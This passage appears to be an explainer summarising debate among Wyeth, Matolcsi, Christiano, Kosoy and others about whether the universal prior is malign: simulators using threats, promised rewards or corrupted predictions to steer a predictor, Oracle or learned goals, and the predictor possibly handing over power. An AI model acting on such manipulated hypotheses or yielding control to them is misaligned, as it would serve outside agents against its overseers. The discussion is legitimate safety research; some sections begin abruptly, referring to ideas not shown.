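Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". In the replies, one commenter imagined a civilization that promises to simulate you trillions of times and reward the copies that obey. Wyeth answered that trillions of simulations wouldn't have trillions of times the weight of one, and that you would learn something when the reward didn't arrive. Threats could stay credible for longer, because someone who always obeys never finds out whether the punishment is real. The commenter pointed out that you might have handed over power before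 the reward failed to arrive, but later agreed that this was unlikely in practice. The first superintelligent AIs would probably rely on common sense, as people do, and would think about problems like this one before adopting a formal method.

Another commenter proposed that the predictor refuse on principle to do what simulators want. Simulators would then gain nothing by simulating it, so it would have less reason to think it is in a simulation. Someone objected that malign hypotheses seem to the predictor like ordinary beliefs about the world. Its model might suddenly predict that most actions will end terribly, and it has to use that model to choose actions. Refusal therefore seems more promising for a predictor that explicitly reasons about simulators, because it can see where the prediction comes from.

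### Weighing the stakes

Matolcsi thinks the Oracle's users' biggest mistake was asking for probabilities. Their decision matters far more if it is real, because it then affects a large part of the universe rather than a small simulation. If a real decision has a million simulated copies but controls a billion times as much as each copy, it should count a thousand times as much as all the copies together. Similarly, Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 on seeing a thank-you message in the sky from the simulators, despite giving it a decent probability, because money would be worth little to someone whose simulation was about to end.

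This could protect a predictor that spreading doesn't protect, but only if the predictor knows what matters. A commenter on Taylor's post made the same suggestion, then pointed out that it moves the problem elsewhere. If an AI learns its goals by watching a teacher, simulators who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt its goals.

### Christiano on realistic cases

Christiano accepts that a reasoner in a computable universe could be vulnerable if it used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior, but he thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself makes poor use of computing power that could have made the predictor smarter. He thinks we should have other reasons to avoid being so much weaker than the agents in our own hypotheses. Just deleting the malign hypotheses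 would leave the predictor even less capable.

Kosoy objected that the predictor infers what the attacker would do without running it, which needn't waste anything. Christiano agreed that this was better but still considered it a bad way to learn about the world. He thought a predictor would do better to learn directly what other agents have learned than to reason about how they reason. His argument is strongest for predictors that run their hypotheses and is less reassuring about the abstract reasoner that Taylor describes.

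Matolcsi also expects that none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, a commenter doubted that AI development was heading towards systems with a separate, naive module for working out where they are, and expected an AI that grew out of a language model trained by reinforcement learning to be able to reject manipulative hypotheses, as people can. Taylor reports a narrower suggestion from Christiano, that neural networks are probably benign if they never reuse parameters for different steps of a computation. Every additional step would then need its own correctly set parameters, which would severely penalize the long computations that a malign hypothesis might need.
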